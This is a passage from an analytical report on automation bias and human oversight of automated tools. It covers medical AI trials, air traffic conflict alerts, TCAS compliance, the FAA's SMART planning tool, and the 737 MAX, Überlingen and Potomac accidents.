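*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade that the researchers had chosen but attributed to an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

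| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Most experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so a trial with few AI errors could have missed the value of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct grade, but was still wrong more than half the time. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how they would have graded the same 12 images unaided. A wrong grade also doesn't always change what happens to the patient, because neighbouring grades can lead to the same follow-up.

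Language models' errors differ in form, often coming with a fluent argument. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the other doctors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

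All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped, but it didn't come close to eliminating the problem. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but the remaining mistakes may not be easier to catch, because a better model may also give more convincing reasons for a wrong answer.

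Another 2025 trial, *From Tool to Teammate* by Everett and colleagues, shows why hospitals still want such tools. In it, 70 clinicians worked with a customised version of GPT. They scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% with conventional reference sources. The AI alone scored 90%. Asking for an independent opinion first is a common proposal for reducing automation bias, but the difference between the two orders was not significant. The trial also didn't use planted errors.

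The best evidence on Bainbridge's second concern, loss of skill, comes from hospitals rather than laboratories. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

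This was not a randomised experiment, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop. Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the computer to mark a growth. Either way, they had become worse at the task they would need to do if the AI missed something.

### Why the Swedish trial doesn't contradict this

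A much larger trial found that AI helped radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, the AI first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, and the radiologists could see the areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

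Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, although that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had also shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to ecancer (2026).

The trial measured how many cancers the whole process found, whereas Dratsch and colleagues measured what radiologists did when the suggestion was wrong. An invented example with totals close to the trial's shows how one figure can improve while the other gets worse:

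| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the cancer | 850 | 665 | 782 |
| AI misses the cancer | 150 | 75 | 23 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 805 |

In this example, of the cancers that the AI misses, radiologists find half when they work without it and only 15% when they work with it. The process still finds 65 more cancers with the AI, because it draws attention to many that the radiologists would have overlooked. The real split could be quite different, since the trial's published totals are compatible with a large loss in the second row or with none.

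For approving a screening programme, the total matters more than the second row. The trial compared the new process with the old one under working conditions, so its result already includes the effect of any automation bias among the radiologists, and health authorities don't need to calculate the total from an estimated catch rate. Screening also found more cancers in the AI group, even though most women in it had one radiologist instead of two, which gives little support to the idea that more human checking is always safer.

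The benefit to patients is still somewhat uncertain. A higher detection rate is not automatically better, because screening can find cancers that would never have caused illness, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. The result is also specific to the AI version, workflow and radiologists in the trial. If a later version missed a different kind of cancer, a hospital would need to know how often radiologists would notice the cancers it missed.

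An air traffic provider can't run an equivalent trial with mid-air collisions as the outcome because they are far too rare. Even serious losses of separation are uncommon at any one centre. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, several women per thousand had cancer, and the researchers could wait two years for the cancers that screening had missed to appear. A provider can compare average performance in a simulator, but it still needs to know how often controllers catch the tool's errors to estimate what happens in the rare cases where the tool is dangerously wrong.

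### From laboratory results to a safety assessment

For each measured catch rate, the table shows how much a human check would raise a tool's tolerable error rate if every uncaught error did harm. The two figures for Dratsch and colleagues are for their least and most experienced radiologists.

| Experiment | Tool's error | Errors caught | Increase in tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rovira and Parasuraman, 2010 | Conflict not shown | 25% | 1.3 times |
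| Skitka and colleagues | Event not reported | 59% | 2.4 times |
| Skitka and colleagues | Wrong action recommended | 35% | 1.5 times |
| Strickland and colleagues | Wrong judgement about a conflict | 73% | 3.7 times |
| Gegoff and colleagues, 90% reliable tool | Wrong vehicle recommended | 65% | 2.9 times |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong grade suggested | 20% and 46% | 1.3 and 1.8 times |

None of these comes near the hundredfold increase that a 99% catch rate would justify. Analysts using CARA could defend a miss rate of either 1% or 30%, but the experiments better support 30%, and several suggest that the true rate is even higher.

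An assessor still shouldn't copy a figure from the table into a safety case. The participants in four of the six rows were mainly students or other volunteers who had an hour or two of training and lacked a controller's knowledge of how traffic normally behaves. Professionals might catch more errors, as the most experienced radiologists did, but the qualified controllers in Rovira and Parasuraman's study had one of the lowest catch rates in the table.

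The tasks were also simpler than real work, which could have raised or lowered the catch rate. Strickland's participants watched one pair of aircraft at a time, and every pair would pass either within 1.5 nautical miles or at least 8.5 apart. They never had to judge a case near the 5-mile limit, where a wrong recommendation would look most plausible. But they had only eight seconds and no colleague at the next desk. Real controllers with a ten-minute warning could return to a doubtful conflict several times.

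The frequency of errors is a more serious problem, because it probably biases most of the results in the same direction. Tools in these experiments were typically wrong between one time in ten and one time in three. A tool that made 20 proposals an hour and one dangerous error in 100,000 hours would make one such error in every 2 million proposals. Most controllers would never see one in their careers. If people check less when they have no recent experience of failure, the experiments overstate how often they would catch that tool's errors.

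Comparisons within an experiment are more trustworthy than the absolute figures. When the same people judge similar aircraft with wrong advice and with no advice, differences in skill and realism largely cancel out. These comparisons give good evidence that wrong advice makes people less accurate than no advice, and Bowden's experiment shows that people can be much less likely to notice a failure with one display than with another. A designer can use such results to choose between two versions of a tool without knowing exactly how often people will catch its errors in service.

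Measuring the absolute catch rate for a tool that seldom fails would require something like Bowden's design, with one unexpected failure per person. After that failure the participant is alert to another, so a second one would be less of a surprise. Supporting a 99% catch rate would therefore take about 300 controllers, all of whom caught the error, which is more than many control centres employ. A provider could spread the test over several years by planting one error in each controller's regular simulator training, as long as the controllers didn't warn each other.

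## What records of working alert systems show

In most of the experiments, tools made mistakes far more often than a certified tool would. Records from working control centres avoid this problem because the traffic, staff and errors are real. They support one argument for treating advisory systems leniently, which is that controllers usually deal with a conflict before the alert appears, so a missed alert often does no harm. But the records rarely show how often a person noticed that a tool was wrong.

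### What controllers do when a conflict alert appears

After several incidents in which controllers seemed not to respond properly to alerts, FAA managers asked the agency's researchers to study normal practice. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) first counted alerts at 22 facilities. The five en route centres among them, which control aircraft between airports, each averaged about 220 conflict alerts an hour at their busiest times. Each centre's total covers many controllers, and an alert that stopped and restarted was counted twice.

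The researchers then compared 607 conflict alerts with voice recordings from the five minutes before and after each one. They counted a response if the controller told a pilot about the other aircraft, gave a relevant instruction or discussed the conflict with another controller. Among aircraft that received a response, 67% received it before the alert. Applying that share to both kinds of facility gives this approximate breakdown:

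| Controller's response | En route centres | Terminal facilities, near airports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 44% |
| Before the alert | 25% | 37% |
| Only after the alert | 13% | 19% |

The researchers classed the first two groups as nuisance or unnecessary alerts, which gives their estimate of 81% to 87%. At en route centres, 31% of these alerts lasted no more than one radar update, or 12 seconds. They calculated that a controller, pilot and aircraft need at least 20 seconds to respond, so the controller's response to such an alert could not have ended it.

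The recordings contain very few examples of the ideal sequence, in which an alert draws attention to an overlooked conflict and the controller immediately turns one of the aircraft. For only three aircraft, the controller's first response was an instruction that came after the alert and was clearly aimed at the conflict. The median delay was 4 seconds. Another 23 aircraft first received an instruction that might have been routine, after a median of 88 seconds. Controllers who waited that long had probably judged that the aircraft weren't in immediate danger.

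The 81% to 87% estimate is probably too high as a measure of useless alerts. An alert that continues after a controller has given an instruction can still show that the instruction hasn't worked. The researchers also counted an alert as a nuisance if nobody responded and no recorded error followed, but controllers may have missed some of those alerts, and the aircraft may have stayed apart by luck. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), by the same researchers, uses the lower figures of 62% for en route centres and 44% for terminal facilities.

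The sample also came from the hours and sectors with the most alerts. Many of these alerts involved military aircraft flying close together on purpose, training flights, or helicopters following agreed paths. About half of the aircraft in the en route alerts belonged to such special categories. A sector with only airline traffic might have far fewer nuisance alerts.

None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample led to a recorded operational error, the FAA's term at the time for a controller allowing aircraft too close together. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because by the rule of three it rules out only rates above about one error in 520 alerts. At 220 alerts an hour, each centre could still have an error about every two and a half busy hours.

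### Do false alerts make controllers ignore true ones?

Allendoerfer and colleagues worried about the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent nuisance alerts make controllers less responsive to genuine ones. They cited research suggesting that professionals do better with no alert than with one that is less than 70% reliable. But they couldn't tell from their own recordings whether nuisance alerts had made anyone respond badly.

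Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the effect in radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. They determined whether each alert was true or false, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long the change took and whether the aircraft lost separation. They classed 47% of the alerts as false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or delayed responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation. As in the FAA study, controllers often acted before the alert.

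The 47% figure is consistent with the FAA's higher estimates, which also count nuisance alerts. The two studies aren't fully independent, however, because Wickens had commented on the FAA team's data analysis.

This is good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect under those conditions, but it can't rule out a moderate one. With only five facilities, the correlation between false-alert rates and slow responses would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. A facility with many false alerts might also have had more experienced controllers, which could have hidden the effect.

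A plausible reason for the result is that controllers can check a conflict alert against traffic they are already watching. If so, the finding wouldn't carry over to a tool that searched for conflicts in the controller's place. A controller who had stopped searching would have less independent knowledge to judge an alert by, and might also miss conflicts that the tool missed.

A more extreme case comes from upper airspace in West Africa. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months, of which experts judged 313 false. The causes included human factors and errors in how the system combined aircraft positions from different sensors. Controllers had other tools for anticipating conflicts, including a conflict probe and monitors that checked whether aircraft kept to their routes and assigned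 altitudes. The paper reports that these tools worked accurately.

The false alerts averaged about one a day, far fewer than the alerts at a busy American centre. But a controller receiving them could still reasonably have concluded that the alert was always wrong. The record includes only two genuine alerts, too few to show how controllers would respond when the alert was right.

### Warning time and unnecessary alerts

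The provider can often reduce nuisance alerts by changing the alert's settings. EUROCONTROL's guidelines recommend testing the settings on recorded traffic and sorting encounters by how much they needed an alert. The provider can then see which unwanted alerts a change removes and which necessary ones it delays or prevents.

Suppose an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute will level off 1,000 feet below another. If the software assumes that the climb will continue and looks 30 seconds ahead, it predicts a loss of separation during the last 1,000 feet of the climb. If it looks 90 seconds ahead, it predicts one during the last 3,000 feet. The longer setting gives the controller an extra minute of warning if the aircraft fails to level off, but produces a longer nuisance alert every time the aircraft levels off correctly.

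The software can avoid this nuisance alert by using the altitude the controller assigned to the aircraft. But if the pilot climbs through that altitude by mistake, the alert may appear only after the aircraft has passed it. The aircraft would reach the other aircraft's altitude 30 seconds later. Allendoerfer and colleagues' minimum response time is 20 seconds, and waiting for the next radar update could add up to 12 more. The setting that removes the most nuisance alerts may therefore leave too little time in the rare case of a pilot's mistake.

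Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended that suppression work like a snooze button. For example, a controller could silence an alert for two aircraft expected to lose separation in 75 seconds, and the alert would return if the time fell to 45 seconds. They also proposed three levels of warning, ranging from small flashing text for a distant conflict to the strongest visual and audible alarm for an imminent one.

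Controllers and supervisors had reasons not to suppress alerts. Many alerts ended before a controller could have entered the command to suppress them, and controllers feared blame if an error followed. In 2000, the US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that the FAA reduce the areas where it suppressed low-altitude warnings. Allendoerfer and colleagues replied that leaving warnings on may be riskier than suppressing them where nuisance alerts are common. The Board's concern is easier to demonstrate because investigators can identify a suppressed warning after an accident but can seldom prove that earlier nuisance alerts caused a controller to ignore a true one.

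Even known faults can persist. In one recording, a controller told a pilot that correctly flown approaches set off low-altitude warnings because someone had programmed the altitude grid wrongly. The controller didn't know whether anyone would fix the grid. Interest in better conflict alerts revived after the 2025 collision near Washington. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would set up a task force to identify improvements to the controllers' conflict alert.

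### Whether pilots follow TCAS instructions

Researchers can compare TCAS's instructions to climb or descend with what the aircraft then did, so they don't have to rely on pilots' reports. Kuchar and Drumm's 2007 article on TCAS describes this kind of monitoring around Boston. When TCAS told pilots to climb, about 13% responded as promptly and strongly as its designers had assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction.

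When both aircraft have TCAS, the international standard allows 4% of collisions to remain if the other pilot responds and 32% if not. If the other pilot responds in 76% of encounters, a figure that counts slow and gentle responses as adequate, about 11% would remain, nearly three times the share when both pilots respond. This estimate treats pilots who moved the wrong way as if they had done nothing, which may understate the danger.

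However, compliance in ordinary encounters may be a poor guide to compliance when a collision is likely. Most TCAS instructions occur in encounters that would not have ended in a collision, so a pilot can disregard one without harm. Some pilots who moved the wrong way may have seen the other aircraft and known it would pass safely.

The Boston data show pilots failing to follow advice that was usually good, while the formula for the tolerable error rate covers failure to reject bad advice. A safety case that assumes people will both follow good advice and reject bad advice needs evidence for each, and training that improves one may worsen the other. TCAS rules largely settle this by requiring pilots to comply, but a controller using an AI tool that proposes turns is supposed to follow good proposals and reject bad ones.

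### The FAA's SMART planning tool

The FAA's newest large deployment, SMART, works much further ahead of time than an alert does. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), published on 22 June, announced a contract with Air Space Intelligence, whose software airlines already used. FedScoop reported that the contract runs for 12 years and is worth nearly $876 million. It covers a new data system for the FAA's national Command Center, which balances traffic against capacity, and SMART, which runs within that system.

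SMART uses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace restrictions to predict congestion, then recommends different routes or departure times. Officials have described very different time horizons. FLYING's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reported that predictions could extend six months ahead, with the first use planned at 24,000 feet and above. In April, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said he expected controllers to receive suggestions for small route changes an hour and a half or two hours before a conflict, instead of 15 minutes, according to Travel Tomorrow.

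Software can't reliably predict two hours ahead whether two aircraft will pass 4 or 6 nautical miles apart. If the wind forecast is off by 5 knots, an aircraft can be 10 nautical miles from its predicted position by then, twice the required horizontal separation. SMART can still help by reducing the number of aircraft expected in the same area at the same time. Much of what the FAA calls a "potential conflict" in its publicity is therefore a scheduling or congestion problem rather than a predicted loss of separation between two particular aircraft.

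The FAA began using SMART around Washington's three main airports on 21 September and extended it to all 22 en route centres on 10 November. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and send recommendations to the Command Center in Virginia, which forwards them to individual facilities. Local managers then decide whether to use them.

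The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls SMART a planning layer and states that controllers "remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated." Duffy has also ruled out replacing controllers with AI. SMART's recommendations pass through several people before they affect traffic, and these people usually have much more time than a controller responding to an alert. But if they all rely on SMART's forecast, they may all accept the same mistake.

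The controllers' responsibility doesn't protect against every error either. If SMART underestimates the traffic in a sector, controllers may have to separate more aircraft than planned. By the time they can see that the sector is busy, the aircraft are already there. The FAA also expects SMART to make more use of existing airspace and create capacity for new operators, so SMART belongs with the tools that EUROCONTROL calls decision support, not with safety nets.

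The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time saved in total. The savings depend on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on its original route. They don't show whether SMART made controllers' work safer or how often its recommendations were wrong.

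### What safety review SMART received

The public record doesn't show which safety approval SMART received. On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause the use of SMART. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they asked whether the FAA had made an In-Service Decision, its formal approval for operational use, and whether it had skipped or shortened any review to meet the September launch date. They also requested any signed safety risk assessment and results from tests in severe weather, with poor data and during outages.

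A White House budget office memorandum cited in the letter may impose further requirements. It classes AI used in "traffic control systems" as high-impact, and agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects with an independent review and train operators sufficiently. The lawmakers asked whether the Department of Transportation had classed SMART as high-impact. A planning tool that sends nothing directly to aircraft might fall outside that category, but the department would need to explain a decision to exclude it.

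The FAA's announcement of the national extension didn't answer the questions about testing and training, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026). On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote that they still hadn't received "any substantive information" proving proper validation. Ryan reports that they asked for an answer by 30 November and raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. The lawmakers' letters show that they had not seen an adequate assessment, but the FAA may have completed one without releasing it.

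The timing of the national rollout is harder to defend. The October letter describes a 90-day evaluation around Washington before any national deployment. Ninety days from 21 September would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA extended SMART nationwide after 50 days. Broderick's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* had reported before the launch that the FAA planned to expand SMART as it validated the process. The FAA may have found the early results sufficient, but the published figures on time and fuel savings don't show what safety standard it applied.

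The October letter says that some frontline staff learned of SMART's launch only days ahead or not at all, and warns that overworked staff may rely too much on automated recommendations. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that air traffic control "leaves zero margin for error" (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). Critics in Rose (2026), *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, objected that SMART wouldn't solve air traffic control's bigger problems.

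FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford argued that better tools would lead to better decisions and called SMART "transformational", according to The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*. Chris Sununu, head of the trade group Airlines for America, praised SMART in June for offering more efficient routes and said airlines were working closely with the FAA. By September, according to the lawmakers' letter, airline officials doubted that the tool was ready to transform operations right away. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Representative Don Beyer's worries, but Beyer joined the request for a pause a week later.

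A nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the extension, added to the concern. The FAA attributed it to a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART, which doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That separation makes some failures less likely to spread, but a bad forecast can still affect traffic through the people who act on it.

The best case for a lighter review is that SMART's errors usually have mild consequences and leave hours to correct them. Requiring the same evidence as for software that turns aircraft would delay useful planning improvements and add little safety. But this argument depends on a hazard assessment that includes overloaded sectors and on evidence that reviewers can recognise a bad forecast. The FAA could publish both without revealing how the software works.

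### What the records leave out

SMART's national extension also removed the easiest way to measure its effects. The FAA could have introduced it at a few randomly chosen centres at a time and compared them with centres still waiting. Because every centre was included on the same date, analysts can mainly compare traffic before and after. Weather, staffing and airline schedules change between seasons, so a fall in delays or losses of separation may have other causes.

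Near misses are a poor substitute for accidents as a measure of safety if people don't report them consistently. Staff may fail to notice a near miss, consider it too minor to report or fear the consequences. If they report one near miss in five before a new tool arrives and two in five afterwards because of a campaign to encourage reporting, the number of reports doubles even if safety hasn't changed. Automatic detection helps with losses of separation, but it can't identify a bad proposal that a controller rejected before any aircraft moved.

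Records usually don't show when a person has caught a tool's error. If a tool proposes a turn towards a third aircraft and the controller chooses a different turn, the radar and voice recordings show only a normal turn and a normal instruction. Allendoerfer and colleagues faced a similar problem, because they could hear what controllers said but couldn't know what the controllers had noticed. Accident records are biased towards errors that people failed to catch.

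Providers could fill part of this gap by recording every recommendation and what people did with it. The October letter asks whether the FAA does this for SMART, and whether local staff can override a recommendation that their managers have accepted. A count of rejected recommendations wouldn't be enough, because people also reject good ones.

In an invented example, staff reject 100 of 1,000 recommendations. Experts later review all 1,000 and find 40 errors, 25 of which staff had rejected. The catch rate is therefore about 63%, while the rejection rate is 10%. If the experts had reviewed only the rejected recommendations, they would have missed the 15 errors that staff accepted. To measure the catch rate, a provider therefore also has to review a sample of accepted recommendations, including those that caused no visible problem.

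## Accidents in which the human check failed

Accident investigators can reconstruct what people saw, heard and did in far more detail than routine records provide. The human check failed in different ways in three aviation cases: the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the collision over Überlingen in 2002 and the collision near Washington in 2025. None of them involved machine learning. The MAX crashes bear most directly on certification, because Boeing and the FAA had counted on the crew's response when they approved the aircraft.

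### The hazard rating that depended on pilots

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). Boeing countered this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to start it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

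MCAS therefore had control authority, with the pilots on the loop. Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't, and classed that hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and correct it. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes turning off all electric trim with two cutout switches.

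Under US guidance, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. In the formula for the tolerable error rate, that ten-thousandfold difference would require crews to lose control no more than once in 10,000 false activations, assuming every uncorrected activation is fatal. Boeing assumed in its assessment that crews would respond in time.

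The rating also affected the design. Under US guidance, no single failure should cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a system that one faulty sensor could trigger. A summary of the Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), identifies a faulty sensor as the only source of data for MCAS, a system Boeing had not disclosed to pilots.

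Boeing used an engineering simulator to test how pilots would respond to MCAS. The simulator moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavier. But the NTSB found that Boeing hadn't simulated a faulty sensor, so the tests left out the other warnings that the same fault would set off. In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS for flight at lower speeds. Pilots assessed the hazards again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the rating.

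### Three flights with a faulty reading

The first crew to face the fault, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, landed safely. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook throughout the flight to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays showed different values. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They countered it several times before the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit also helped. The captain reported some of the warnings after landing, but the KNKT summary describes an incomplete entry in the defect record, and nobody fixed the fault.

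The same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October with a different crew. They countered the first nose-down movement, and MCAS acted again about five seconds later. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, a setting in which MCAS doesn't operate. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but not fully the last few times. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. All 189 people on board died.

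On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to read 59 degrees too high shortly after lift-off. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and three seconds later the captain partly corrected it. Five seconds after he finished, MCAS acted again. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two short nose-up trim inputs, which suggests the crew had restored the electric trim. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

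| Boeing's assumption | What happened on the accident flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement | It came with a shaking column and conflicting displays |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to pull continuously on the column |
| Pilots immediately trim away the extra force | Both crews did so, but not always fully, and MCAS acted again |
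| Pilots follow the memorised procedure | The Lion Air crew never used the cutout switches, and the Ethiopian crew used them when the aircraft was already badly out of trim |

The human check failed at different steps in the two accidents. The Lion Air crew noticed the nose dropping and corrected it more than 20 times without working out the cause. A record of individual corrections would seem to show that they caught more than 20 errors. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches but couldn't complete the recovery.

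MCAS is known to have acted on a false reading on three flights, and two of them crashed. If crews lost control only once in 10,000 activations, the chance of at least two crashes in three flights would be about 3 in 100 million. The implied figure of 1 in 10,000 was clearly wrong, even though three flights are far too few to estimate the true rate and other crews may have dealt with activations that nobody reported.

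### How the rules on pilot response changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reported that FAA guidance had let manufacturers assume how pilots would respond without clearly directing them to consider several simultaneous alerts. The board wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX with those alerts included, and the FAA to extend the reassessment to most other passenger aircraft. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the board also asked the FAA to develop "robust tools and methods" for validating assumptions about pilots and to write them into its regulations and guidance.

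Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act required the FAA to make rules under which manufacturers that significantly change an existing design must assess failures using "realistic pilot response times" and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind the assessment. Manufacturers must also disclose systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. Congress cited the NTSB's recommendations by number, and the NTSB later urged it to do so again.

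In August 2024 the FAA revised its main safety-assessment rules for airliners, focusing on hidden faults that become dangerous when combined with a later failure. Neither the 2020 law nor the 2024 revision sets a minimum share of failures that pilots must catch. Assessors also need to know more than a realistic response time. The Lion Air crew repeatedly countered the plane's nose-down movements but did not find the cause, and a test of reaction time alone would have missed that failure.

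Redesigning MCAS was a more direct remedy. Before lifting its ban on MAX flights in November 2020, the FAA required software that compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots can't hold the nose up with the control column alone. It also required simulator training. Pilots still have to respond to a failure, but one bad sensor no longer sets off repeated nose-down movements that they have to diagnose while other alarms sound.

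### Überlingen and the late correction

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing tracks over southern Germany. One was a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board, most of them Russian schoolchildren, and the other was a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots. The Swiss company Skyguide was responsible for both from its control centre in Zurich. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published its report in 2004.

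One controller was working two positions while his colleague rested, a practice that Skyguide's managers had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a delayed airliner towards Friedrichshafen on another frequency. During maintenance, technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode that removed the visual conflict alert from his screen, and nobody had told him. The main telephone system was also off for maintenance, and the backup line was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert about two minutes before the collision and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through.

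| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tu-154 to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 32 | The audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody hears it |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tu-154 |
| 13 | The 757's crew reports that it is descending on a TCAS instruction |

The 757's crew followed TCAS and the Tu-154's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

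The controller should have separated the aircraft several minutes earlier. When he noticed the conflict, he gave an instruction that would have made sense without TCAS, but he couldn't see the instructions TCAS was giving the crews. If he had stayed silent, the Tu-154's crew would probably have climbed, so his late correction was worse than none. The formula for the tolerable error rate leaves out this kind of harm.

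The BFU also found that international and company rules were inconsistent about what pilots should do when TCAS and a controller disagreed. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow TCAS. This removed a human check, because a controller who spots a wrong TCAS instruction can no longer expect the crew to disregard it. The change is probably still worthwhile, because TCAS has more up-to-date information than a controller.

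Überlingen also shows how an assessor who treats backups as independent can overestimate the protection they give. The same maintenance work had taken both the visual alert and the main telephone out of service that night, and Skyguide's managers expected a single controller to handle the traffic.

### Washington and the alert that worked

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives this sequence:

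| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 57 s | The controller tells the helicopter about the jet. The instructor pilot reports it in sight and asks to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agrees |
| 26 s | The conflict alert sounds, and "CA" flashes beside both aircraft on the radar display |
| 20 s | The controller asks the helicopter whether it has the jet in sight |
| 17 s | He tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a brief press of a transmit switch in the helicopter blocks those words |
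| 15 s | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation |
| 7 s | The conflict alert stops |

The alert started again at about the moment of collision. The jet's crew saw the helicopter roughly one second before impact, and the helicopter's crew apparently never saw the jet. The instructor had probably mistaken another aircraft's lights for the jet's, as several aircraft were approaching in the dark.

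The alert appeared in time for the controller to act, and he responded six seconds later, after finishing an exchange with another helicopter. FAA rules required him to warn both crews immediately, giving each the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, an instruction such as an immediate turn or climb. The NTSB concluded that a standard warning to either crew could have averted the collision. The margin was small because a controller, pilot and aircraft need at least 20 seconds to respond, as Allendoerfer and colleagues had calculated, and only 20 seconds remained when the controller first spoke to the helicopter.

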